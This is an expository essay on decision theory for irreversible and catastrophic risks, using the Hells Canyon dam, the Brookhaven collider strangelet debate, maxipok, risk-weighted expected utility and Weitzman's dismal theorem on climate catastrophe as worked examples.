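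Under this rule, delay isn't always better. If the canyon will turn out to be worth either 100 or 80, the average is still 90, but waiting is worth only 95, so we should build now. Waiting is also worth less when the study is less reliable. In the original example, waiting is worth 111 if the study is right 80% of the time, and the study must be right at least about 64% of the time to justify the delay. If the answer takes n years and the dam loses 10 in value each year, waiting is worth 130 − 5n, so waiting five years is better than building now, but waiting ten years is worse.

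This also changes the earlier advice to build immediately or never. The example dam loses value with time, as Fisher and colleagues assumed, but under the best plan there is an even chance of building it next year.

To check that waiting is better because the dam is permanent, suppose that engineers could remove the dam next year and restore the canyon perfectly for free. The dam's first year is worth 10, and we assume that the canyon's value all comes from later years. Building now, and restoring the canyon if it proves to be worth 160, then gives 10 + 125 = 135. This beats waiting, even though losing the canyon for good would be as bad as before. Waiting is better again if restoration costs more than 20, so an act can be irreversible enough to matter even when it is possible to undo.

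If the numbers are utilities, an agent who satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including continuity, will wait, even without a special dread of loss. The averages must be finite, though, and in some models of climate damage they may not be. People seem to follow this logic, at least in the laboratory. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) had subjects choose a portfolio first and an investment later. They found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information take a less irreversible position today.

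### Two senators who agreed to wait

Idaho's two senators, Frank Church and Len Jordan, proposed a ten-year moratorium on new dams in the canyon for opposite reasons, as Ewert (2001) explains in *Evolution of an Environmentalist*. Church leaned towards preserving the river and thought a delay would give its defenders time to prove their case. Jordan thought the delay would show that Idaho needed another dam for irrigation.

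Their alliance makes sense in the example. If p is the chance that the canyon is worth 160, waiting is worth 90 + 70p, building now is worth 100, and a permanent commitment to preservation is worth 20 + 140p. Waiting is best for anyone who puts p between 1/7 and 1, so people who disagree sharply about the canyon's value can still agree to wait and find out what it is. A private firm that waited might have lost the site to a rival, but the government controlled the licence and could wait on everyone's behalf.

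Church entered the Senate championing a large federal dam in Hells Canyon. But in 1958 a fish trap failed at one of Idaho Power's construction sites and thousands of salmon and steelhead trout died, which contributed to his doubts about the damage dams cause.

Many preservationists opposed the moratorium because they feared it would help Jordan get his dam. It also did nothing to stop building along the banks, which could spoil the canyon in the meantime. The bill passed the Senate and failed in the House. After Jordan retired, Church joined three other senators in backing a stronger bill, which became the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-199* (1975) and banned new dams in the area. Even this ban leaves open the choice to build a dam, since a later Congress can repeal the law.

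By then energy was expensive. A White House memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *12/31/75 S322 Hells Canyon National Recreation Area Oregon and Idaho* (1975) put the lost power at the equivalent of 11 to 18 million barrels of oil a year, depending on the size of the project. The Federal Power Commission recommended a veto because it wanted to keep the final decision for itself, but President Ford signed the bill.

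### Precautions are hard to undo too

The same memo cites an industry estimate that a coal plant with the output of the smaller project would need some $500 million more in capital. Money spent on a power plant is hard to get back if the canyon later proves less important than people thought. In a discussion of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, points out more generally that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm it prevents. The economist Charles Kolstad applied this to climate policy in the 1990s. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, but investment in equipment for cutting emissions is also hard to reverse.

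Suppose a town can build a sea wall at an unrecoverable cost of 60. Without the wall, the expected flood damage this year is 10. Next year the town will learn whether later damage would be 200 or nothing, which are equally likely.

building the wall now: cost 60

waiting, and building only if necessary: 10 + 1/2 · 60 = 40

never building: 10 + 1/2 · 200 = 110

An analyst who ignored the coming information would build now, because building next year without that information would cost 70. If the town takes the information into account, it should wait. The same reasoning that justified leaving the canyon undammed here justifies delaying a precaution, and would do so until this year's expected damage exceeded 30.

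In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) recommends that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm buy an "option" to prevent it later. The same reasoning applies to the canyon, but an option can cost too much. We should pay 10 to keep the canyon open for a year but not 40, and we know this only because we have probabilities and values. Regulators who lack them can't work out the right price from this principle. Sunstein's case for caution doesn't rest entirely on irreversibility, because he has a separate principle for catastrophic harm, which calls for special precautions against the worst case.

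In the later article *Irreversibility* (2010), he observes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. He distinguishes the value of staying flexible from the uniqueness of some losses. Hells Canyon involves both, but they support different arguments. If we already knew that preserving the canyon was worth only 20, it would be just as unique and its loss just as permanent, but waiting would have no value. The canyon's uniqueness is a reason to assign a higher value to preserving it.

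### When learning weakens the case for caution

In the example we either build or don't. The result holds less reliably when we choose how much to build, or how much of a possibly harmful product to consume. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a condition for determining whether the prospect of information favours the more flexible choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails for agents with a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning that they are reluctant to shift consumption from one year to another.

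Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study a product whose consumption may cause damage later, and science gradually reveals how much. They find that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if the agent's prudence is more than twice its absolute risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′ and measures dislike of risk. Prudence is −u‴/u″ and measures how strongly a future risk makes the agent save today.

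Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) is a standard family of utility functions in which a parameter γ sets how fast extra consumption loses value. At consumption c, risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion, as their condition requires, only if γ is below 1. With γ at 2, a common assumption, the prospect of better science is no reason to cut back sooner. Someone who will know more next year can adapt then, which makes the future less dangerous and reduces the need for a reserve. In this family the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1/γ, so agents with a high γ have a low elasticity.

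These results concern only the effect of expecting to learn. An agent with a γ of 2 may have strong reasons to limit a dangerous product today because it dislikes the damage so much.

### Losses that leave no one to learn

An irreversible act can be worth doing as an experiment if most of what is at stake survives it. Suppose there are ten canyons like the one in the example, either all worth 160 or all worth 20, and only damming one will reveal which. Damming all ten now gives 1,000. Damming one and using the result to decide about the other nine a year later gives 100 + 9 · 125 = 1,225.

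Human extinction allows no such experiment, since there is only one humanity and nobody would be left to use the result. It would also end every later choice people might have made, including those unrelated to its cause. A mistaken dam floods one canyon, but the people who built it can still restore rivers elsewhere or spend the money from selling its power on something else.

Quasi-option value depends only on information that arrives while the choice is still open, so the same formula applies to extinction. But that information has to come from theory, small-scale tests or lesser accidents. If those can't show whether an act is safe, waiting a year provides no useful information, and the case for refusing must rest on how bad extinction would be and how likely the act is to cause it.

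## The particle collider: how small a chance of destroying the world is acceptable

In 1999 two groups of physicists had to judge whether an experiment might destroy the Earth. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Newspaper articles and a letter in *Scientific American* had raised the possibility of a disaster. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) uses the episode to ask how improbable a catastrophe must be before such an experiment may go ahead. He had found no serious attempt to answer that question.

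The disaster that worried people most involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A strangelet could destroy the Earth only if stable strange matter exists and small lumps of it can carry a negative charge. The collider would also have to produce such a lump, and the lump would have to survive long enough to come to rest in the surrounding matter. It would then fuse with one nucleus after another until it had consumed the planet. Physicists generally find the arguments against the existence and production of such lumps convincing. If those arguments are wrong, though, the remaining steps are plausible.

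Both groups also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, so if the collider could make a killer strangelet, nature should have made some already. Yet the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays, and stars don't explode often enough to suggest that strangelets are destroying them. From these facts the groups worked out how large the risk could be. Their answers varied with their assumptions about how strangelets form, move and break up. Kent multiplied the results by the world's population, then about 6 billion:

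| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound for ten years of running | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, intermediate | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

In its first version, the Brookhaven group gave bounds ten times higher and still described one chance in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error." The other group, from the European laboratory CERN, wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, or 50 million ten-year runs. If each run had a 2-in-100-million chance of ending the world, the chance that one would do so is 63%.

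After Kent criticized these statements, the Brookhaven group removed its reassurances and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. But as Kent understood it, the US government had authorized the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still linked to it.

### Why count expected deaths

Each person's own risk at the main bound is tiny. Kent compares it to a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. The figure of 120 comes from multiplying that risk by the 6 billion people who would all face it. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called this multiplication "absurd".

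Kent defends the multiplication by first considering a collider that is certain to kill 120 bystanders. He thinks no government would have authorized it, and guesses that most people would set the limit below ten deaths. He then assumes that society does not prefer a gamble with lives to the certain loss of the same expected number, and that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. On these assumptions, a 2-in-100-million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. If the badness of k deaths instead rises with k², as in the steeper of the two functions used earlier for Keeney's definition, the gamble is as bad as about 850,000 certain deaths.

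These figures are upper bounds, not forecasts. Each is the largest risk consistent with what we observe, and if current theory is right, the true risk is zero. Kent tests a bound by supposing that the risk is as high as the bound allows and asking whether we would still go ahead. If not, the bound isn't reassuring enough by itself, though it may still form part of a convincing case. The Brookhaven group came to emphasize that the theoretical arguments are enough on their own, a question Kent deliberately leaves open.

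The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a note added in 2015, Kent points out that the lunar bounds correspond to a risk at which cosmic rays would have made one dangerous strangelet on average during the Moon's lifetime. At that risk, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Excluding a risk with 95% confidence requires an average of about three, which triples the lunar bounds and raises the 60,000 expected deaths to 180,000.

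### Three in a million

The best-known figure for a risk of this kind comes from Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Scientists at Los Alamos had considered whether a bomb might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. In a 1959 magazine interview with the writer Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower.

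No such calculation seems to exist. The Los Alamos report on the question gives physical reasons why the reaction would not spread, but no probability. Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had invented the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large."

The figure is worthless as an estimate, but it may still be evidence of Compton's preferences. He never corrected Buck's account, and Kent infers that he regarded three in a million as close to the limit. If so, Compton was roughly indifferent between no test and a test with that chance of ending the world, which is a matching lottery of the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern used. For him, the loss of everything was about 333,000 times as large as the gain from the test. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, his limit allowed about 7,000 expected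 deaths for the sake of a weapon in a world war, whereas the benefit Brookhaven offered was knowledge of basic physics.

### From nuclear waste to 10⁻¹⁵

Instead of asking physicists what they would tolerate, Kent looked at what regulators already required. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board had set rules for sites that store solid nuclear waste. The risk of serious harm to the people most exposed had to stay below one in 100,000 a year, and operators had to keep reducing it until it fell below one in a million. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent takes five as representative, which gives

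10⁻⁶ · 5 = 5 · 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year

Dividing by 6 billion people gives about 8 · 10⁻¹⁶, which he rounds to 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. The main bound for the collider is 2 · 10⁻⁹ a year, about two million times above that limit. Even the least cautious lunar bound is 2,000 times too high.

Risk aversion lowers the limit further. If badness rises with the square of the number of deaths, the same waste rule implies a limit of about 7 · 10⁻²⁵ a year. Counting future people also lowers the limit. Kent supposes that Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, with each person living a century. That comes to 10¹⁷ lives, roughly ten million times the present population, and lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

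He finds some support in the Board's guidelines, under which people living at any time in the future must get at least as much protection as people alive now. But that rule protects people who will exist, and doesn't settle whether it is a loss if people never come to exist. Kent admits that it is hard to say who would bear that loss. He suggests asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. Someone who answers no can ignore the 10⁻²² figure but still has to deal with the 10⁻¹⁵ one.

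Kent thinks that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have considerably lowered the bounds on the collider's risk. But he concedes that it may be impossible to justify a very low probability with enough confidence to meet such a standard, because an argument for a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ is only as reliable as its least certain assumption.

Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a more lenient standard, the "asteroid test." Under this test, a man-made risk is acceptable if it is below roughly 10⁻⁹ a year, because an asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. The test also assumes that we must accept the natural risk, but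 people are already working on ways to deflect asteroids.

### The collider as an expected-utility problem

Kent's limit leaves out the benefits of the experiment. Suppose a safe run is worth as much as saving ten lives, in line with his guess about what people would tolerate, and that extinction costs 6 billion. If the chance of destroying the world is p, then

running the collider: about 10 − 6,000,000,000 · p

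not running it: 0

The collider is worth running if p, the probability that it destroys the world, is below about 1.7 in a billion. Its expected utility is −110 at the main bound and 9.88 at the least cautious lunar bound. If extinction instead means losing 10¹⁷ lives, the limit falls to 10⁻¹⁶, and none of the published bounds is low enough.

An expected-utility maximizer needs an estimate of p for this formula, so the theoretical arguments count. Someone who is 99.9% sure that these arguments are right, and who puts the risk at the main bound if they are wrong, gets a p of 2 in 100 billion and runs the collider if only present lives count. Kent warns that the two kinds of evidence are not independent, because the bounds also rest on theoretical assumptions. If the theory were wrong, the true risk might be above the bound.

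### Ignoring small risks

Regulators often disregard risks whose probability is below some threshold, and call them *de minimis*, from the Latin for trifles. Under this rule, the size of a disaster doesn't matter if its probability is below the threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the collider passes on the main bound but fails on the most cautious lunar bound.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a theory of how people should choose should not include a threshold below which risks can be ignored. Writers have proposed thresholds of one in 10,000 and one in a million, but any exact figure looks arbitrary. A sensible figure also depends on how many people are at risk. A one-in-a-trillion chance of death for each person is trivial in a village of 100 but means 100 million expected deaths in a population of 10²⁰.

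If the threshold varies with the context, someone has to choose the context. Suppose a chemical's risk is below the threshold in each town, but it is almost certain to kill someone across all the towns. Officials who decide town by town will ignore a nearly certain death. To avoid this, they would have to consider the whole population over time and every other chemical that people might later introduce. No regulator can do that, and the point of a cutoff was to save effort. The claim that the collider was safe for 500 million years has a similar flaw, because a risk that is negligible in one run is not negligible over 50 million runs.

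Their other objection applies to rules that ignore small risks completely. Suppose two playground paints are identical except that one might cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the cutoff, the rule treats the paints as equally good, although the paint without the risk is at least as safe for every child and safer for some.

The philosopher Martin Smith would ignore possibilities that are abnormal instead of improbable. A possibility is abnormal, roughly, if it would need a special explanation if it happened. A particular lottery ticket winning is improbable but not abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, object that his approach still relies on a threshold, and Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. A killer strangelet would surely need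 a special explanation, so his approach might allow us to ignore it whatever its probability. But we could call it abnormal only if we trusted current theory, and the two groups had used evidence from the Moon and the stars to avoid depending on theory alone.

### The worst case and the OK outcome

Maximin, which compares only worst cases, gives no guidance about the collider, because an asteroid could wipe out humanity whether or not Brookhaven runs its experiment. If we consider only the dangers the collider adds, maximin forbids it at any p above zero, along with every other experiment for which someone can describe a possible route to extinction.

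Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010), in *Asteroids*, combine the two approaches by maximizing expected utility subject to a limit on the worst outcome. They complain that the expected cost of an asteroid that ended the human species is only $500 million to $92 billion, far less than that of global warming. Their calculation prices extinction as lost output of about $120 trillion a year, so an analyst who finds the result too low can raise that price without changing the rule. For the collider, a limit that excluded extinction would rule out both options.

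The philosopher Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule does use probabilities. The rule is to maximize the chance of an "OK outcome," meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Suppose the asteroid risk is one in ten million over ten years and there are no other dangers. The chance of an OK outcome is then 99.99999% without the collider and 99.999988% with it, if the collider's risk, p, is at the main bound. Maxipok therefore forbids the experiment, and would even if p were 10⁻³⁰. It would allow the experiment only if the knowledge gained reduced other existential risks by more than p.

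An agent that cares only about the chance of an OK outcome satisfies the continuity axiom, because its utility function has just two values. But it would be indifferent between a world with a cure for cancer and the same world without one. If it also prefers the better of two equally safe worlds, it violates continuity, as did the agent that put survival before money.

Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that it can recommend actions that do harm. Suppose terrorists with biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing extinction this century, and a strong world government would remove the risk. The government would also be authoritarian and permanent, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the value of the future given that we avoid it, the government changes expected value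 by

(P_new − P_old) · K_old + P_new · (K_new − K_old)

If K is 100 without the government, this comes to 0.01 · 100 + 1 · (−5) = −4. Followers of maxipok consider only the first term, so they choose the government.

It would be safe to ignore the second term if almost every possible future were either close to the best or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and considers two arguments for it, but finds neither strong enough. The first is that any decent civilization might gradually improve until it was close to ideal, though an immortal dictator could learn what is morally valuable and not care. The second is that value may have an upper limit that a free, peaceful and happy world would nearly reach. Few people would give up such a world for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of extinction. The paper adds that groups with different aims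 may divide up the future's resources, which would leave its total value between the two extremes.

A rule of thumb can be worth keeping despite a counterexample if it usually gives the right answer. Maxipok works well in the collider case if future lives count. An expected-utility maximizer who values extinction at −10¹⁷ also refuses any risk above 10⁻¹⁶, so here the two give different answers only for risks too small for anyone to measure. They also differ in cases like the world government, where safety requires a large and permanent loss.

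### Peterson's impossibility proofs

Both maximin and maxipok give catastrophe a special place. Peterson (2002), in *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion*, set out several conditions that a catastrophe-averse rule ought to meet and proved that they are inconsistent. He concluded that we should give up "rigid" aversion to catastrophe, including maximin and some versions of the precautionary principle, and he considered a less rigid kind. He published a related proof in 2006 that does not require exact probabilities. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, lists its four conditions, which in slightly simplified form are:

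1. Precaution: if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, the agent prefers the one that is less likely to do so, as long as the chances are not negligible and differ by enough.
2. Trade-offs: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely fair one more likely, some non-negligible cut in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
3. Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the agent does not prefer the other.
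4. Order: the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

The conflict is mainly between precaution and trade-offs. Suppose Brookhaven could use a gentler beam that made a discovery less likely but also reduced the risk of disaster. Under the trade-off condition, some reduction in risk would make the gentler beam exactly as good as the full one. But if that reduction is large enough for the precaution condition to apply, the gentler beam has to be better.

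Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof's logic but rejects some of its conditions. He argues that precaution rests on the idea that ordinary gains cannot make up for a fatal outcome, so its defenders have no reason to accept the trade-off condition. He also objects that the proof assumes a list of possible outcomes, whereas many people think precaution matters most when nobody has such a list, as with the unexpected damage to the ozone layer.

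*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* responds with a proof that doesn't require preferences to be complete or transitive. Suppose two beams are equally likely to destroy the world, but one is more likely to lead to a discovery. Common sense requires us to choose that one. A strict precautionary rule considers only the chance of catastrophe, so it rules out neither. The paper acknowledges that a defender of the rule could let the discovery break the tie, but the paper's second proof would still apply. An agent that breaks ties this way is lexicographic, like the one that spent its last euro on a one-in-a-trillion gain in safety.

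To avoid that extreme, a precautionary rule might ignore small differences in catastrophic risk. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that such a rule violates transitivity if it also allows some trade-offs. For example, a collider might receive a thousand upgrades, each of which adds some knowledge and a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe. A laboratory that ignores differences of that size will prefer each upgraded machine to the one before. But the final machine adds a one-in-a-million risk compared with the original, and the laboratory may well prefer the original. A rule that ignores catastrophic risks below a threshold can be transitive, but whoever uses it has to assess together every policy they will ever consider, much as Lundgren and Stefánsson found for cutoffs.

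### Giving bad outcomes more weight

An agent can be cautious without drawing a line between catastrophes and other losses. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility describes this kind of caution. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

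In Buchak's theory, the agent starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. With two outcomes,

REU = u(worse) + r(chance of the better) · [u(better) − u(worse)]

The function r rises continuously from 0 at probability 0 to 1 at probability 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance gets a weight of only 1/4, so Sheila values the risky reserve at 25 and takes the 49.

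For the collider, the better outcome has a probability of 1 − p, so the weight on disaster is

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

When p is small, p² is negligible and disaster has almost exactly twice its normal weight. The 120 expected deaths at the main bound count as 240, and the highest acceptable risk falls from about 1.7 to 0.8 in a billion. More generally, r(p) = pᵏ multiplies the weight of a small chance of disaster by about k. Lowering the limit to Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ a year would require a k of about 170,000, and an agent with that k would weight a 99.99% chance of a prize at less than one in ten million. By comparison, counting future lives makes extinction about ten million times as bad without any aversion to risk.

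The theory also gives special value to removing a risk altogether. Stefánsson notes that an expected-utility maximizer values cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to zero exactly as much as cutting it from 51% to 50%, and that one might doubt the two are equally valuable. With r(p) = p², the first cut is worth about twice as much as the second. Buchak's agents give up independence but still satisfy continuity, so they will always accept some small enough risk of extinction for a benefit.

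### An argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew's own use of the theory leads to an alarming conclusion. He assumes that the value of the future is its total happiness minus its total suffering, measured in years of extremely happy life. He then considers four possible futures. With r(p) = p¹·⁵, a moderate degree of risk aversion, their weights are approximately:

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
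|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 15 in 100 million |

A donor can raise or lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, with the other probabilities changing in proportion. Lowering it adds about a billion units of expected utility, because the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But after risk-weighting, the miserable future has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, mostly because the happy future's weight is only about 1/300 of its probability. The miserable future's weight is 1.5 times its probability. The donor should therefore make extinction more likely. Someone who accepted these numbers would count a small chance that the collider would destroy the world quickly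 as a reason in favour of it.

The result depends heavily on how unlikely the long happy future is. If the long happy future had a probability of one in 1,000 and the miserable future one in 100,000, the ratio between them would be the same, but an agent with this risk function would work to prevent extinction. Pettigrew doesn't endorse hastening extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the way he values futures, or with judging acts only by their consequences, and he takes no position.

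He also argues that people who are not risk-averse should act as if they were. Imagine that someone leading seven other climbers on a rope must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Three of the eight would rather turn back and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that we should give extra weight to the more cautious when a choice could seriously harm others. Buchak goes further and holds that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should use the most cautious one that is reasonable.

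Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) replied to Pettigrew in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, published alongside his paper in *The Monist*. They think the climbing example shows only that we should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. Giving someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash seems fine even if they might be risk-averse, since it can't harm them.

They add that today's choices affect who will exist and what attitudes those people will have. Suppose a couple can have a child now, who will have a risky life and grow up cautious, or a different child later, who will have a safe life and grow up loving risk. If the parents go by the attitude of whichever child they have, they should always have had the other one.

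In their last objection, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept the risk aversion. In Pettigrew's example, raising the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 lowers the chance of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. Work against permanent totalitarianism, or against other things that could make a long future miserable, might achieve the same reduction directly. That would shift the probability to middling or happy futures, which is better than shifting it to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that extinction could come about peacefully, since a few people who kept having children could prevent it. Anyone trying to bring it about would probably have to use something like war or engineered disease, and might make a long and miserable future more likely.

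## Climate catastrophe and Weitzman's dismal theorem

Kent's calculations for the collider gave finite answers because he multiplied a small probability by a finite number of deaths. Climate economists usually value losses with a utility function that has no lowest value, so the expected loss can be infinite even when catastrophe is very unlikely. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that under fairly standard assumptions, society would give up an unlimited amount of consumption today to guarantee a little extra in the future. He called this the dismal theorem.

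### A utility function with no lowest value

The function comes from the CRRA family, in which γ sets how fast extra consumption loses value. For any γ other than 1 it is

u(c) = c¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ)

and for γ = 1 it is the logarithm of c. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, then u(c) = −1/c. Today's utility is −1. Half of today's consumption has a utility of −2, a hundredth of it −100, and a millionth −1,000,000. Utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and it does so for every γ above 1. In the other direction, no fortune can raise it above 0. An agent with γ at 2 would therefore turn down a coin toss between half of today's consumption and any finite fortune.

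Under CRRA, an agent's attitude to the risk of losing a tenth of its consumption is the same whether it is rich or poor. Economists can estimate γ from how people save and invest, but nobody has observed people choosing between a hundredth and a millionth of normal consumption, so the utility function's values at those levels come only from the formula.

### Learning how uncertain the future is

Weitzman compares the present with a time about two centuries from now. Let c be consumption then, after climate damage, and let y be its logarithm. How much would people give up today for each small, guaranteed unit of extra consumption in the future? The answer is the expected value of that unit, measured in today's consumption:

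price = β · E[c⁻ᵞ] = β · E[exp(−γy)]

Here β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future utility. If y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, this becomes

price = β · exp(−γμ + γ²s²/2)

Take β = 1, γ = 2 and μ = 1, so that the typical future is about 2.7 times as rich as today. With no uncertainty (s = 0), the price is 0.14, since richer people need the extra unit less. The price rises to 0.22 if s is 0.5, to 1 if s is 1, and to about 403 if s is 2. It is finite for every s but grows very quickly as s increases.

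Now suppose that people don't know s and have to learn it from data. Weitzman thinks of s as a rough measure of how strongly the climate, and through it the economy, responds to greenhouse gases. He starts with probabilities for s that fall in proportion to 1/sᵏ, a conventional way to represent ignorance of scale. Each observation then divides the probability of a very large s by roughly s, so after n observations that probability falls in proportion to 1/sⁿ⁺ᵏ.

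The price is now the average of exp(2s² − 2) over all possible values of s. If n + k is 12, going from s = 5 to s = 10 divides the probability by 2¹², or 4,096, but multiplies exp(2s² − 2) by about 10⁶⁵. The imbalance grows with each further doubling, so the average is infinite. With a million observations, the probability falls much faster as s increases, but the growth of the exponential still outweighs that fall at larger values of s.

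Uncertainty about s gives y what statisticians call a fat tail. Under a normal distribution, the probability of an extreme loss falls faster than exponentially with the size of the loss (in logarithms), but here it falls only as a power of that size. The two distributions look almost the same in the middle, where the data are. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, traces the fat tail to work by Michael Schwarz in 1999 and the infinite expectation to John Geweke in 2001. Weitzman combined the two and applied them to the climate.

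The result holds for any β above zero. Economists had been arguing about β since the British government's Stern Review of 2006, which gave future generations almost the same weight as the present one and recommended deep cuts in emissions. The theorem suggested that the worst cases might matter more than the discount rate.

Weitzman averaged 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled, and found about a 5% chance of more than 7 °C. After allowing for gases released by thawing soils and similar effects, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude." The evidence has since improved, and in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, put the 90% range for a doubling at 2 to 5 °C. Better evidence makes the extreme temperatures in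 Weitzman's example harder to defend, but it can't refute the theorem, which holds for any finite amount of evidence.

### A floor tied to the value of a life

Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He assumed that people die if their consumption falls below a level D, and he gave death a utility of 0. When γ is 2, the utility of consuming c is then 1/D − 1/c. To find D, he used the extra pay that people require to accept a risk of death. λ is that pay, as a fraction of consumption, divided by the risk. If λ is 100, a person requires 1% more consumption to accept a one-in-10,000 risk. With today's consumption set to 1, λ equals 1/D − 1, so D = 1/(1 + λ).

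Suppose there is a probability q of a catastrophe that ends civilization. The largest share of consumption, w, that society would give up to remove the risk satisfies

1/D − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q) · (1/D − 1)

which gives w = qλ / (1 + qλ). With q at 0.5%, the results are:

| λ | Floor on consumption, D | Share society would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% of today's | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
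| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

Estimates of what people will pay for their own safety support a λ of about 100. Weitzman thinks λ should be much higher for civilization, or for life on Earth, but he has no way to measure it. The floor makes the answer finite, but it can be 33% or 98% depending on λ, whose value at that scale is unknown.

The formula for climate damage creates a similar problem. Most models divide consumption by 1 + aT², where T is the warming in degrees. Weitzman prefers to multiply it by exp(−aT²). If a is 0.004, both formulas give a loss of about 2.5% at 2.5 °C, so observations of mild warming can't distinguish them. At 20 °C, the usual formula leaves 38% of consumption and the exponential one leaves 20%. At 30 °C, they leave 22% and 3%.

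Weitzman concludes that anyone who ignores the tail in a cost-benefit analysis of climate policy must show that it doesn't matter. He would also move research money from the most likely outcomes to the extreme ones, and to emergency measures such as cooling the planet artificially. This advice is sensible even if one doubts the theorem, but it doesn't settle how much a government should cut emissions.

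### An infinite price for the first unit

The theorem concerns the price of a very small guaranteed transfer to the future. The economists Horowitz, Lange and Karp pointed out that an infinite price for the first unit does not mean society should hand over everything. Suppose future consumption will be either 1 or, with a probability of 1%, zero. Weight the future equally with the present and let γ be 2. If we can store a share a of today's consumption safely, we should maximize

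−1/(1 − a) − 0.01/a − 0.99/(1 + a)

Storing nothing gives an expected utility of minus infinity, so storing a little is worth any finite sacrifice. But the best share to store, a, is only about 13%, because further units are worth much less once people are sure of something to live on. If the risk is one in a million, the best share is about 0.6%.

Millner replies that no climate policy works like a sealed storeroom. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so some chance of catastrophe may remain whatever we do. Suppose that at high temperatures consumption falls in proportion to 1/Tᵈ and the probability density of warming falls in proportion to 1/Tᵍ. Expected utility is then finite only if

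g > 1 + d · (γ − 1)

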